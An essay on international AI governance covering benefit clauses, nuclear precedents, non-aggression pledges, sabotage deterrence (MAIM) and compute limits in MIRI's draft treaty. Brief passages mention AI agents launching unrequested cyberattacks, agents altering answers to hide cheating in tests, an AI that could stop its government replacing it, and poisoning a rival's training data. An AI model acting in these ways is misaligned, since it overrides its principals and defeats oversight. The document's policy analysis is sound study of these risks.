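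Experts disagree about whether sharing technology would calm an AI race. Ho and colleagues think that any country would lose less by falling behind if a neutral group of states had good technology. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which shared technology brings a trailing state close enough to the leader to start racing. The outcome probably depends on whether the technology lets the recipient train the next frontier model or only use the current one.

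Money is the most flexible benefit, since the recipient can spend it on AI or on clean water. It may also be the hardest to obtain. Under the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and others proposed in 2019, AI companies would promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, while the promise still cost them little. OpenAI began with a similar idea, a cap on investors' returns, but Dennis and colleagues cite reports that it planned to drop the cap to attract investment. Governments could tax the profits instead, but would then have to agree which countries have a claim to them. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) points out that the value AI creates may depend on workers, data, energy and natural resources in many countries besides the one where the company is based. It mentions royalties, formulas for dividing profits and internationally governed funds as ways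 to share the revenue.

The coalition also has to decide what it owes countries outside it. Anything that protects everyone, such as safety tests, incident warnings and fixes for software flaws, should go to everyone without conditions. The United States shares satellite-tracking data even with China, as Dennis and colleagues note, because a collision in orbit is bad for everyone who uses space. Members can reserve frontier models and computing power for one another, which gives outsiders a reason to join and lets the coalition attach safety conditions to access.

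### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Nuclear technology is the best-documented case of states exchanging restraint for benefits. In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, give some of their uranium and fissionable material to a new international agency. The Eisenhower Library's transcript, *“Atoms for Peace” Address Before the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1953), describes a guarded fuel bank that would supply medicine, agriculture and especially electricity for the "power-starved areas of the world". Each contribution would also leave less material for bombs. Eisenhower thought a great virtue of the plan was that it could begin without worldwide inspection, which would have aroused suspicion on both sides.

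Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, but the fuel bank did not develop as Eisenhower had hoped. The nuclear powers mostly supplied reactors and materials directly to countries they chose, and kept building bombs. The IAEA's own reserve of reactor fuel, in Kazakhstan, received its first uranium only in 2019.

The 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), turned the idea into a formal bargain. In Article I, the nuclear-weapon states, defined as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. In Article II, all other parties promise not to make or acquire them. In return, Article IV recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them all to "the fullest possible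 exchange" of equipment, materials and information. In Article VI, every party undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and nuclear disarmament.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the obligations of states without nuclear weapons are much easier to check than what they were promised in return. Article III requires these states to accept IAEA safeguards, which track nuclear material through inspections and accounting. Talks with the agency had to begin within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and the resulting agreements had to take effect within another eighteen months. Article IV, which covers the benefits, specifies no quantity, date or supplier. Article VI requires only negotiation on disarmament, so a nuclear power can keep its weapons for decades and maintain that it is complying.

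The most specific benefit clause in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is Article V, which promised states without nuclear weapons a share in any benefits from peaceful nuclear explosions, at a price that excluded the cost of research. In the 1960s, some engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with such explosions. The technique never became practical, and no state received anything under the article. If a coalition promised access to one named AI model, that promise could likewise be obsolete within a year.

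The bargain as a whole has still achieved much. According to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, the treaty has 191 parties. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although alliances and great-power pressure also help explain this. The IAEA supports peaceful nuclear work through technical cooperation projects, which Dennis and colleagues cite as a precedent for training AI specialists.

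Many states without nuclear weapons resent the lack of progress on disarmament. In May 2026, the five-yearly review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended without agreement for the third consecutive time. Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* blames the five nuclear-armed parties for the lack of meaningful new disarmament steps in the draft. The talks broke down over Iran. The United States insisted on language faulting Iran, while Iran objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities, according to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. Other countries could conclude that accepting inspections does not protect a facility from attack. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist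 six months on*, finds continuing disputes over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

### India's 1974 test

India refused to sign the NPT, but it had already received nuclear help in return for promises of peaceful use. Canada supplied the CIRUS research reactor, and in 1956 the United States agreed to provide the heavy water needed to run it. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified documents, describes the safeguards on both as weak. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel and used it in the device it exploded on 18 May 1974.

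India had agreed to use the heavy water for research into and use of atomic energy "for peaceful purposes". It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and maintained that it had kept its word. The United States had warned in 1970 that it would not accept this reading, because nobody can distinguish a peaceful explosion from a weapons test. Pierre Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, had also warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. But the agreements still required only that the use be "peaceful". In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a State Department cable from the day of the test, Schneider (1974) acknowledged that India read the agreement differently and found no sign that its officials had lied about their plans.

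Canada stopped supplying fuel and equipment, but the Soviet Union took its place. The suppliers evidently needed common rules. Seven of them, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed on guidelines in 1975. National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes a "trigger list" of items that members would export only under IAEA safeguards. The members also promised restraint in selling the most sensitive technology, such as plants for enriching uranium, because the NPT's export rules covered equipment and materials but not technology as such. According to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, members agreed in 1993 to require safeguards on all of a recipient's nuclear activities, with narrow exceptions, before making any significant new supply commitment. A country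 could no longer import a reactor for peaceful use while keeping a separate programme closed to inspectors.

The guidelines remain voluntary, and they have not ended the resentment. France had feared that poorer countries would see the group as a cartel of nuclear "haves", and this became a common complaint. Years later, the group exempted India from the rule on full safeguards, which gave India access to nuclear trade without joining the treaty. States that had renounced nuclear weapons still had to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities.

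India's test is a good reason to define what a recipient may not do, rather than the purposes it may pursue. A promise to use chips "for beneficial purposes" would leave each state to judge its own training runs, whereas a limit in FLOP would give everyone the same measure. The test also shows why AI suppliers need common rules, so that one doesn't supply a recipient that another has cut off for cheating. But the more closely suppliers cooperate, the fewer other suppliers an honest recipient can turn to if they act against it.

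### A benefit clause, tested

Suppose a middle power agrees to stop training frontier models in return for the use of other countries' models. Two governments that host frontier developers, A and B, agree to supply it and pass laws obliging their companies to comply. The benefit clause might read:

1. As long as the recipient trains no model above the coalition's FLOP limit, at home or in facilities it controls abroad, A and B will each give its public services and licensed companies the most capable model on sale to their own citizens, from the day of release.
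2. Each supplier will reserve capacity worth $200 million a year at market prices, and will charge the recipient only the running costs.
3. A supplier may block a user for misuse if it sends its evidence to an independent panel within 48 hours. Access resumes after 14 days unless the panel upholds the block.
4. No supplier may restrict access because of any other dispute.
5. If one supplier breaks these terms, the other will make up the shortfall within 72 hours. For each day of lost service, the recipient will collect twice its value from a $200 million deposit that the supplier has placed in advance with a bank in a third country.

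Now A quarrels with the recipient over fishing rights and orders its companies to cut off the recipient's service. If the clause had ended with the second paragraph, the recipient would have a very strong legal case but only half its service. Under the full clause, B restores the missing half within three days, and the recipient collects about $1.1 million a day (twice $200 million, divided by 365), which the deposit can cover for six months.

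A more cunning government would have its companies accuse one hospital after another of misuse, without mentioning fish, and would use the panel's 14 days to apply pressure. The drafters could prevent this by starting compensation on the first day and requiring the recipient to repay it if the panel upholds the block.

The clause offers less protection against a determined great power, which could afford to lose $200 million. B's help is also less reliable the more B depends on A. If B is A's military ally, or runs its data centres on chips that A can stop exporting, the recipient in effect has only one supplier. Since nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, an independent pair would probably include one from each country, and neither government would like having the other's models in a partner's ministries.

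A backup that neither supplier controls would help. The coalition could keep a sealed copy of a slightly older model in a neutral country, with enough chips to run it for the recipient's hospitals and other essential services. Coalition staff would operate it, so the recipient would never hold the weights. The coalition would have one more copy to guard, but an older model would be less dangerous than the newest one if stolen.

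The recipient might also ask for a sixth paragraph, releasing it from the training limit if the suppliers cut off its access for 90 days. The limit protects every country, so a dispute about fish should not remove it, though the request seems fair because the recipient gave up training in exchange for access. The release might not help much either, because the recipient's best engineers could have left by then and new data centres would take years to build. The recipient would do better to keep some engineers and chips at work below the limit, adapting models to local needs and testing them for safety, so that it could run at least its most important services on its own.

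## Writing a non-aggression commitment

Nearly every state has already promised not to attack the others. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter requires members to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 51 preserves their right to self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". To add much to these rules, a new commitment has to cover harmful acts that the Charter leaves out or leaves unclear, and it has to hold while one state is becoming much stronger than the rest.

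### Acts a commitment could forbid

Armed attack is the simplest case because the Charter's rules apply whatever the weapon, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in its 1996 opinion on nuclear arms. They therefore cover attacks aimed by AI systems. Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons concern which systems states may use at all. Governments disagree about how early a threatened state may strike first. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept it against a danger that might take years to appear. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, which Israel called self-defence. A strike on a rival's half-trained AI model would be even harder to justify as self-defence.

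Victims can usually trace a missile, but they may struggle to prove that a government intended an attack by an AI agent that chose its own target. AI agents from leading companies have already launched cyberattacks while trying to complete other tasks, so a government could plausibly blame its software. Drafters can remove this excuse by making each member responsible for every AI system its forces and agencies operate, whatever orders the system was given.

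Most governments agree that the Charter also applies to cyberattacks, and that a cyberattack would count as force if it caused as much destruction as a bombing. *Deterring Attacks on Big Data* explains that the victim may defend itself if the cyberattack amounts to an armed attack. Few cyber operations are that severe. The Stuxnet worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant around 2010. Many lawyers call this a use of force, but according to the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, no state has ever called it one.

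States disagree about whether lesser intrusions break a binding rule of sovereignty because, as Kurosaki (2026) explains in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, such a rule would protect a state from foreign hackers but also restrict its own hackers abroad. Identifying an attacker can also take months and often relies on secret intelligence that the victim won't publish. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, expect AI to make identification harder because it could imitate another country's coding style and methods. A coalition could respond by listing systems that members may never damage or alter, such as hospitals, power grids and nuclear command networks, and by appointing a technical panel to weigh the evidence. It would be wise not to ban spying, since no great power would obey the ban and members may need spying to detect cheating.

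Sabotage of data centres has already occurred. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon's facilities in the Gulf. The company told Fortune (2026) that two sites in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and that a drone landing nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the attacks and said the sites supported American military and intelligence networks, so nobody had to investigate who was responsible. Just Security concludes that Iran's bombardment of the Emirates and Bahrain began an international armed conflict with both countries.

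Once a war has begun, a different body of law governs which buildings an army may attack. According to a lawyer quoted by The Intercept (2026), an army may attack a data centre only if that particular centre is actually serving military operations at the time and hitting it would bring a definite advantage. The researcher Vincent Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that the Amazon target was very probably civilian and the strike therefore unlawful. But a site that serves both civilians and soldiers can qualify as a military objective, according to *Clouds of war*, a study from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). Members could reduce this danger by keeping military computing in separate, declared buildings.

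Covert sabotage is harder to deal with. A state might, for instance, plant examples in a rival's training data that teach its model to make mistakes. The Lieber Institute thinks such operations would usually fall below the threshold for a use of force, and the developer might never discover that the faults were deliberate. The commitment should therefore forbid tampering with another state's AI whether or not it causes physical damage.

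International law only partly covers coercion by a state with a decisive AI lead. The leader may not threaten to disable a neighbour's air defences unless it hands over territory, because Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans threats of force. That ban does not extend to economic pressure, since delegates at the 1945 conference that drafted the Charter rejected a Brazilian proposal to include it. Customary international law forbids coercing a state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself, but nobody has settled where hard bargaining becomes coercion. If the leader told its neighbour to leave an alliance or lose the AI models its hospitals use, everyone would know who had made the threat, since a threat only works if the victim knows what to do. They would still dispute the motive, because the leader could say it was withdrawing the models for safety reasons. Drafters can avoid that dispute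 by listing the only permitted grounds for suspending a service, as in the benefit clause described earlier.

The Charter offers even less protection against interference in another state's politics. Hacking vote-counting machines probably violates the customary rule against intervention, but running thousands of fake accounts may not, because it isn't clear that even dishonest persuasion is coercion. Governments also influence foreign voters openly, through broadcasters such as the BBC World Service and Deutsche Welle. A practical rule would let a government argue for anything under its own name but forbid it to conceal its part in a campaign. Covert campaigns are probably the hardest breach to attribute, because a government can hire contractors and AI can write like a local. Proof may arrive only after the election. Members could at least require their AI companies to keep usage records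 for a year and show them to the technical panel when another member presents evidence of a covert campaign.

### Why a rising power cannot easily bind itself

A state far enough ahead in AI could ignore these prohibitions, and the other states know it. A simplified example shows how this could cause a war that nobody wants.

Suppose A and B are equally strong and everything they might fight over is worth 100 points. In a war today, each would have an even chance of winning it all and would lose 15 points in damage. B can expect 35 points from fighting (50 minus 15). But A is building superintelligence, which would raise its chance of winning a later war to 95%. A could then expect 80 points from fighting (95 minus 15), so it would have no reason to leave B more than 20.

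A doesn't want a war now, so it offers B 45 points forever, which is more than the 35 B would get from fighting. But B knows that once A has superintelligence, A will do better by breaking the agreement and taking 80. A's present leaders may be sincere, but they can't bind whoever governs A in ten years. B therefore attacks, because war now gives it 35 points and waiting gives it at most 20. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. War is tempting in this example because A's chance of winning is about to rise by 45 percentage points, which is worth more than the 30 points that both sides together would lose by fighting.

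Real governments would not know these numbers. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a short essay, argues that people will probably recognise the decisive moment only in hindsight, so B could not safely wait for it. But nuclear weapons make an attacker's losses far greater than in the example. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable every nuclear weapon, and adds that a state able to win a war may still find the losses too great. If A would lose 35 points in a later war instead of 15, it could expect only 60 from fighting and might leave B as much as 40, so B would do better to wait.

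### Possible remedies

Shared control would prevent A from gaining the advantage alone. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* recommends a joint AI programme under international oversight, with more demanding milestones as trust grows. This would solve the problem if no member could run the system without the others, but the country hosting the machines could seize them by force. Members could make seizure less useful by dividing the model's weights, or the keys to them, among several countries, though the host would still have the chips and could start training a replacement.

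Limits on capability would stop the balance from shifting, but they need to apply early. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) recommends setting the limit at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can observe, rather than waiting until AI can do AI research by itself. An early limit would make everyone wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI. It would also have to change as training became cheaper, and each side would still need proof that the other was complying.

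A gradual transition would give B time to react. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven advances, with no single moment at which one state can seize absolute power. In the example, if A's chance of winning rose in nine steps of five percentage points, no single step would be worth a war, as long as A compensated B after each. But A's chance of winning would still reach 95%. Gradual steps protect B only if B gains strength too, for example by receiving each new model before A begins the next. This protection would also fail if AI took over AI research and compressed years of progress into a few weeks.

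Outside guarantees would bring in other states to defend B. They could protect a small country from a middle-sized one, or from a leader whose advantage is still modest, but would offer little protection against a state that had become stronger than all the guarantors combined.

Delaney considers a more unusual remedy, in which the United States would write rules into its AI models that forbid them to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block any attempt to build a new AI without those rules. Delaney doubts that the US government would accept such strict limits. Foreign inspectors would also have to confirm that no unrestricted copy existed. And people could no longer correct an AI system that could stop its own government from replacing it, so this remedy for domination could cause a loss of control.

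Capability limits and shared control deserve the most attention because they work before the balance of power shifts. The other remedies are useful additions, but each works only if the leader stays weak enough, or patient enough, to keep its word.

### How earlier pledges fared

In August 1928, fifteen states signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact, and most other governments soon joined. They renounced war "as an instrument of national policy" and promised to settle their disputes peacefully. The pact did not define aggression or provide any means of enforcement. During the negotiations, the United States had insisted that each country alone would decide when it was acting in self-defence. Japan, one of the first signatories, used this freedom in 1931, when its officers blew up a section of railway in Manchuria, blamed the Chinese and occupied the region. Japan never declared war. Italy invaded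 Ethiopia four years later. A non-aggression commitment for AI should therefore forbid specific acts instead of "war" or "aggression", and let somebody other than the accused decide whether an exception applies.

Assurances to states without nuclear weapons are narrower. A negative assurance is a nuclear power's promise not to use its nuclear weapons against such states. A positive assurance is its promise to seek help for them if someone else attacks them with nuclear weapons. Most negative assurances have exceptions, for instance for a country that attacks alongside a nuclear-armed ally. Most are also political declarations, which a new government can revise.

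Nuclear-weapon-free zones turn such declarations into law. In the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, Latin American and Caribbean states agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of their region. By 1979, all five recognised nuclear powers had ratified an attached protocol, promising in return not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against these states. The 1995 treaty for South-East Asia also covered the waters around each country, through which the nuclear powers sail their ships and submarines, and for more than 25 years none of the five signed its protocol. Middle powers could copy the Latin American design by agreeing among themselves not to train models above a certain size, and inviting the United States and China to sign a protocol promising not to attack or coerce them with AI. They should keep its scope narrow enough for both to sign.

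The 1994 Budapest Memorandum is the closest precedent for a state that gives up a dangerous technology in return for promises. Ukraine had inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal from the Soviet Union, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons, and the *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine's accession to the Treaty* (1994) committed Russia, Britain and the United States to respect its borders, refrain from force and avoid economic coercion intended to subordinate Ukraine to their interests. They also promised to seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, and to "consult" if questions arose about these commitments.

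Ukraine had asked for guarantees resembling an alliance, but none of the three was willing to give them (Euromaidan Press, 2014). The United States and Russia reaffirmed their promises in 2009 (Polskie Radio, 2025). In 2014, Russia seized Crimea. Ukraine requested consultations, but Russia did not attend. The promise to go to the Security Council did not apply because Russia had not used nuclear weapons, and Russia could have vetoed any resolution anyway. In February 2022, Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It had promised to respect Ukraine's independence in return for Ukraine's accession to the NPT (Czolij, 2022).

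The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Trashes US-Russian-British Memorandum on Ukraine* notes that the memorandum had no mechanism to activate its assurances, and argues that its signatories did not regard it as binding. In 2013, when Belarus, which had received the same promises, complained that American sanctions broke the clause on economic coercion, the US embassy answered that the memorandum was not legally binding. A state that gives up frontier AI should therefore insist on help that arrives automatically, such as equipment already in the country and sanctions already written into members' laws, not just a promise of later discussions in which the attacker holds a veto.

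Defenders of such pledges reply that a pledge can be useful without preventing every war. The Kellogg-Briand Pact did not stop Japan from seizing Manchuria, but in 1932 the United States cited it when refusing to recognise the conquest, and the League of Nations soon took the same position. After the Second World War, the judges at Nuremberg relied on the pact when they convicted German leaders of waging aggressive war. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro credit it with ending the old rule that a conqueror could keep what it took. Similarly, 141 states voted in the UN General Assembly in 2022 to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and very few states have recognised Russia's annexations.

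This reply is convincing about the long run, although nuclear weapons, trade and American power also help to explain why conquest became rarer. A clear pledge makes a breach easier to name and punishment easier to organise. But condemnation takes effect slowly, and it affects only a state that still needs something from other states. It would be much more useful against a country with a two-year lead in AI than against one that had already won.

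### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, start from the same problem but reach the opposite conclusion. In 2025, they argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with espionage and covert interference in training runs, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only if those failed. Because every state would expect this, they reasoned, none would try to seize a monopoly. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reject peaceful assurances as a substitute for deterrence, writing that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful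 purposes would not reassure Russia.

Delaney breaks the theory into three claims, using China as the threatened state: that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, that it is willing to attack to prevent this, and that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Delaney considers these claims about 70%, 60% and 60% likely, assuming each time that the previous ones are true, which makes the chance that all three are true about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that a theory can be unlikely even when each of its steps is fairly likely. Even success, as Delaney defines it, might delay American AI by only six months.

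*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that states may end up threatening sabotage without anyone choosing it. States have done this kind of thing before, as when the Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's nuclear programme. The paper adds that a stable balance would require each side to be able to see and damage the other's projects.

Many critics doubt that states would see enough of each other's AI progress. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI advances gradually, and Wildeford and Delaney ask how much progress would justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how either side could misread the other. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. Or they might miss a better algorithm, as when the low-cost Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised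 American officials in January 2025. If each government feared that the other was about to attack, both would be tempted to strike first.

The sabotage might also fail. MIRI notes that developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, sabotage slowed AI development but never stopped it. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if better security made covert sabotage impossible, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the balance would become dangerously unstable.

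The threat may not deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, observe that a government loses its AI programme whether it gives in or is attacked, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid an attack. It could also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

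Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence. Governments would be frightened and badly informed even if nobody had thought of MAIM, and they would be safer if they discussed in advance what would provoke them. Hendrycks and Khoja propose one red line, the point at which large numbers of AI systems carry out AI research without people. They cite projections that superintelligence would then take months or years to arrive, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a threat can be vague, since nobody has tested exactly how bad a cyberattack on American infrastructure must be to bring a nuclear response. Even a rival that refused to stop would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and fear of sabotage would give reluctant governments a reason to accept inspections.

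The defence of vagueness is not very convincing, because everyone notices a national blackout, while machines take over research gradually and inside private companies. The argument about inspections is better, since few governments open their laboratories without some pressure. But MIRI finds it circular, because a state needs inspections to know when sabotage is justified, and under MAIM it would obtain them by threatening sabotage.

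Mazarr's alternative is close to a non-aggression pact. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, while continuing their own AI development and closely monitoring each other's. Mazarr admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to work, and relies mainly on resilience, which includes dispersing and protecting data centres so that an attack would achieve little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also prefer resilience to either racing or restricting progress. MAIM, by contrast, requires data centres to remain exposed. A coalition must also choose between protecting data centres and leaving them exposed, because hiding and fortifying a data centre makes it harder to attack but also makes it easier to break a limit on training undetected.

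### Multi-sovereign deterrence

Multi-sovereign deterrence is a proposal to combine the threat of sabotage with close cooperation. Its members would set up an international organisation to control most of the computing power used for frontier AI. The organisation would gather the chips at a few monitored sites and allow the most advanced research only there. It would punish violators first by restricting their access to the best models and eventually by cutting off their computing power.

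Members would also keep the means to act without the organisation, in case somebody captured it. A minority of them, perhaps 30%, could switch off chips remotely. As a last resort, any state with the necessary weapons could bomb the sites, which would be far from cities to reduce deaths. In the earlier example, A could no longer count on keeping the shared system if it seized it, because B could destroy it.

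The low voting threshold would prevent a dangerous majority from protecting its own project. But in a coalition of 100 states, any 30 could threaten to shut down everyone's AI services until they got their way on something else. Similarly, a nervous government might use the right to bomb after a false alarm.

The proposed route to this system would be even harder to reconcile with non-aggression. France, Britain and other European states would announce, in deliberately vague terms, that they might respond to advanced AI development outside a cooperative framework. Their response would start with market restrictions and could escalate to cyberattacks and finally missile strikes, even against an ally. The author calls this a warning rather than a threat, because the aim is an agreement that would benefit the target too. However, Article 2(4) makes no exception for well-meant threats of force.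 It is also difficult to imagine a French president ordering a strike on an American data centre. The author argues that France's nuclear weapons would deter nuclear retaliation, but is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm overall.

### Can a coalition renounce attack and still reserve force?

Hendrycks and Khoja would say that it can, because they regard sabotage of a bid for total power as self-defence. A force clause based on their view might read:

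> Members will not attack one another. A member may nevertheless use proportionate force against any AI project, anywhere, that it reasonably believes threatens its survival.

A shutdown clause would rely on consent instead:

1. No member will use force against any state's AI facilities, or damage or disable them by cyber operations, whether or not that state belongs to the coalition.
2. Members keep their right of self-defence against an armed attack. Training an AI model is not an armed attack.
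3. Each member agrees in advance that the coalition may switch off any data centre on its territory where an independent panel finds a forbidden training run.
4. If a member prevents this, or if the project is in a non-member state, the others will stop supplying it with chips, cloud services and repairs within 72 hours, and will ask the Security Council to act.

Suppose a non-member connects 200,000 advanced chips in a desert for weather forecasting, and one member's spies mistakenly report a forbidden training run. Under the force clause, the member could bomb the site that night and afterwards claim that its belief was reasonable. Under the shutdown clause, the non-member would lose its supplies until it invited inspectors, so the mistake would cost money but kill no one.

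If the spies are right, the shutdown clause might fail, because the chips already in place would keep working, a single veto could block the Security Council, and the training run might finish in a few weeks. Supporters of the force clause can fairly argue that this case matters most, but a government convinced that its survival was at stake would probably attack regardless of what it had signed. Under the shutdown clause, it would break the agreement by attacking and have to justify itself to the other members, as Israel had to justify the Osirak raid. The force clause would give every member a ready-made excuse to attack in much less desperate cases.

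Cyprus shows how a right reserved in a treaty can become an excuse for invasion. In a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the new republic's constitution, and each reserved the right to act alone to restore it. Turkey cited this right when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek military government, and its troops are still there. If members of an AI coalition reserved a similar right to attack any data centre in the world, outsiders would also have good reason to arm themselves against the coalition.

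The shutdown clause is therefore the better draft, and its third paragraph gives the coalition a lawful way to stop a member's project. An act does not legally wrong a state that has validly consented to it, so switching off that state's data centre would not be aggression. However, a government could withdraw its consent by leaving the coalition without warning, and then post soldiers around the data centre. The clause should therefore require a year's notice of withdrawal and switches that work without the host's help. A government could still remove a switch, but if the switch sent a signal every hour, the panel would know within hours.

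## Setting limits on AI and checking them

Under the shutdown clause, a panel may switch off a data centre where it finds a forbidden training run. Members must decide which runs to forbid, and the panel must be able to detect those runs among millions of chips doing legitimate work. The two tasks depend on each other, because a strict limit that nobody can check restrains only the members who would have complied anyway.

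### Three kinds of limit

A coalition can limit the compute used to train a model, the capabilities a model shows in tests, or the research people may do.

Compute is the easiest to measure. A developer can calculate in advance how many FLOP a training run will take, and an inspector who knows the number of chips and how long they will run can make the same calculation. A compute limit restricts any attempt to make models more capable by making them bigger or training them on more data, whatever the developer intends. It also restricts large but harmless projects unless the coalition exempts them. It does not restrict improvements that need little training, such as letting a finished model reason for longer before it answers.

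A compute limit also becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for any given capability. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the compute needed falls threefold each year. Suppose a coalition forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP because it considers the resulting models too dangerous. A developer could train an equally capable model with about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two, far below the limit. The coalition could cut its limit by two-thirds every year, but it would then have to inspect universities, small companies and eventually people with a good home computer. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about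 sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study for RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude that no fixed limit is likely to hold indefinitely. They propose using verification mainly to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments can prepare defences before everyone can afford the same capabilities. If governments needed more time, they could also restrict chip production and the most expensive experiments with new algorithms, though Baker and colleagues warn that this would be costly.

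A capability limit more directly targets what governments fear. It might forbid any model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and it would not go out of date as algorithms improved. But nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so testing can only identify a dangerous model after it exists, when someone could already steal it. Tests can also miss abilities that a better prompt would later reveal, and AI agents have already altered their answers to hide cheating. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the developer was using the same model they had tested, so a coalition would still need to check chips.

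Only limits on research directly address better algorithms. They are the hardest limits to define, because the same idea may improve both a medical tool and a general-purpose model. They are also the hardest to check, because a few people with ordinary computers can do important work. And they restrict what scientists may study and publish, which a democracy should be reluctant to do.

### MIRI's draft agreement

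Scher and three colleagues at MIRI combine all three limits in the most detailed draft AI treaty so far. Compute is the main limit, research restrictions keep it effective, and capability tests help determine when to change it. The United States and China would lead the halt, and each would have a veto.

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which it calls the Strict Threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, was trained with about three times as much. Companies could keep running existing models above the limit, of which there were between 50 and 100 by mid-2025, but could not retrain any of them with more than 10²³ FLOP. Developers could freely train models with less than 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to submit their code, their data and an estimate of the compute to the coalition's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors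 at the site would both have to approve the run, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could also order a pause if the model began to show worrying abilities.

Other proposals set much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four that give a number. One would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP, and two would ban it above 10²⁷, a thousand times MIRI's figure. The limits differ because little is known about where the danger begins. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because of this uncertainty, and to allow for algorithms improving before the agreement took effect.

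To enforce the limit, members would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips, and members would update it every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips, but would have to house them in buildings open to inspection and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors had certified its destruction. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a registered building, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them.

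The text of the draft treaty gives members 120 days to find and register all their clusters. Under a more realistic timetable in an appendix, they would register clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Negotiators would do better to use the appendix's timetable, because if every member missed the 120-day deadline, they would all be in violation from the start.

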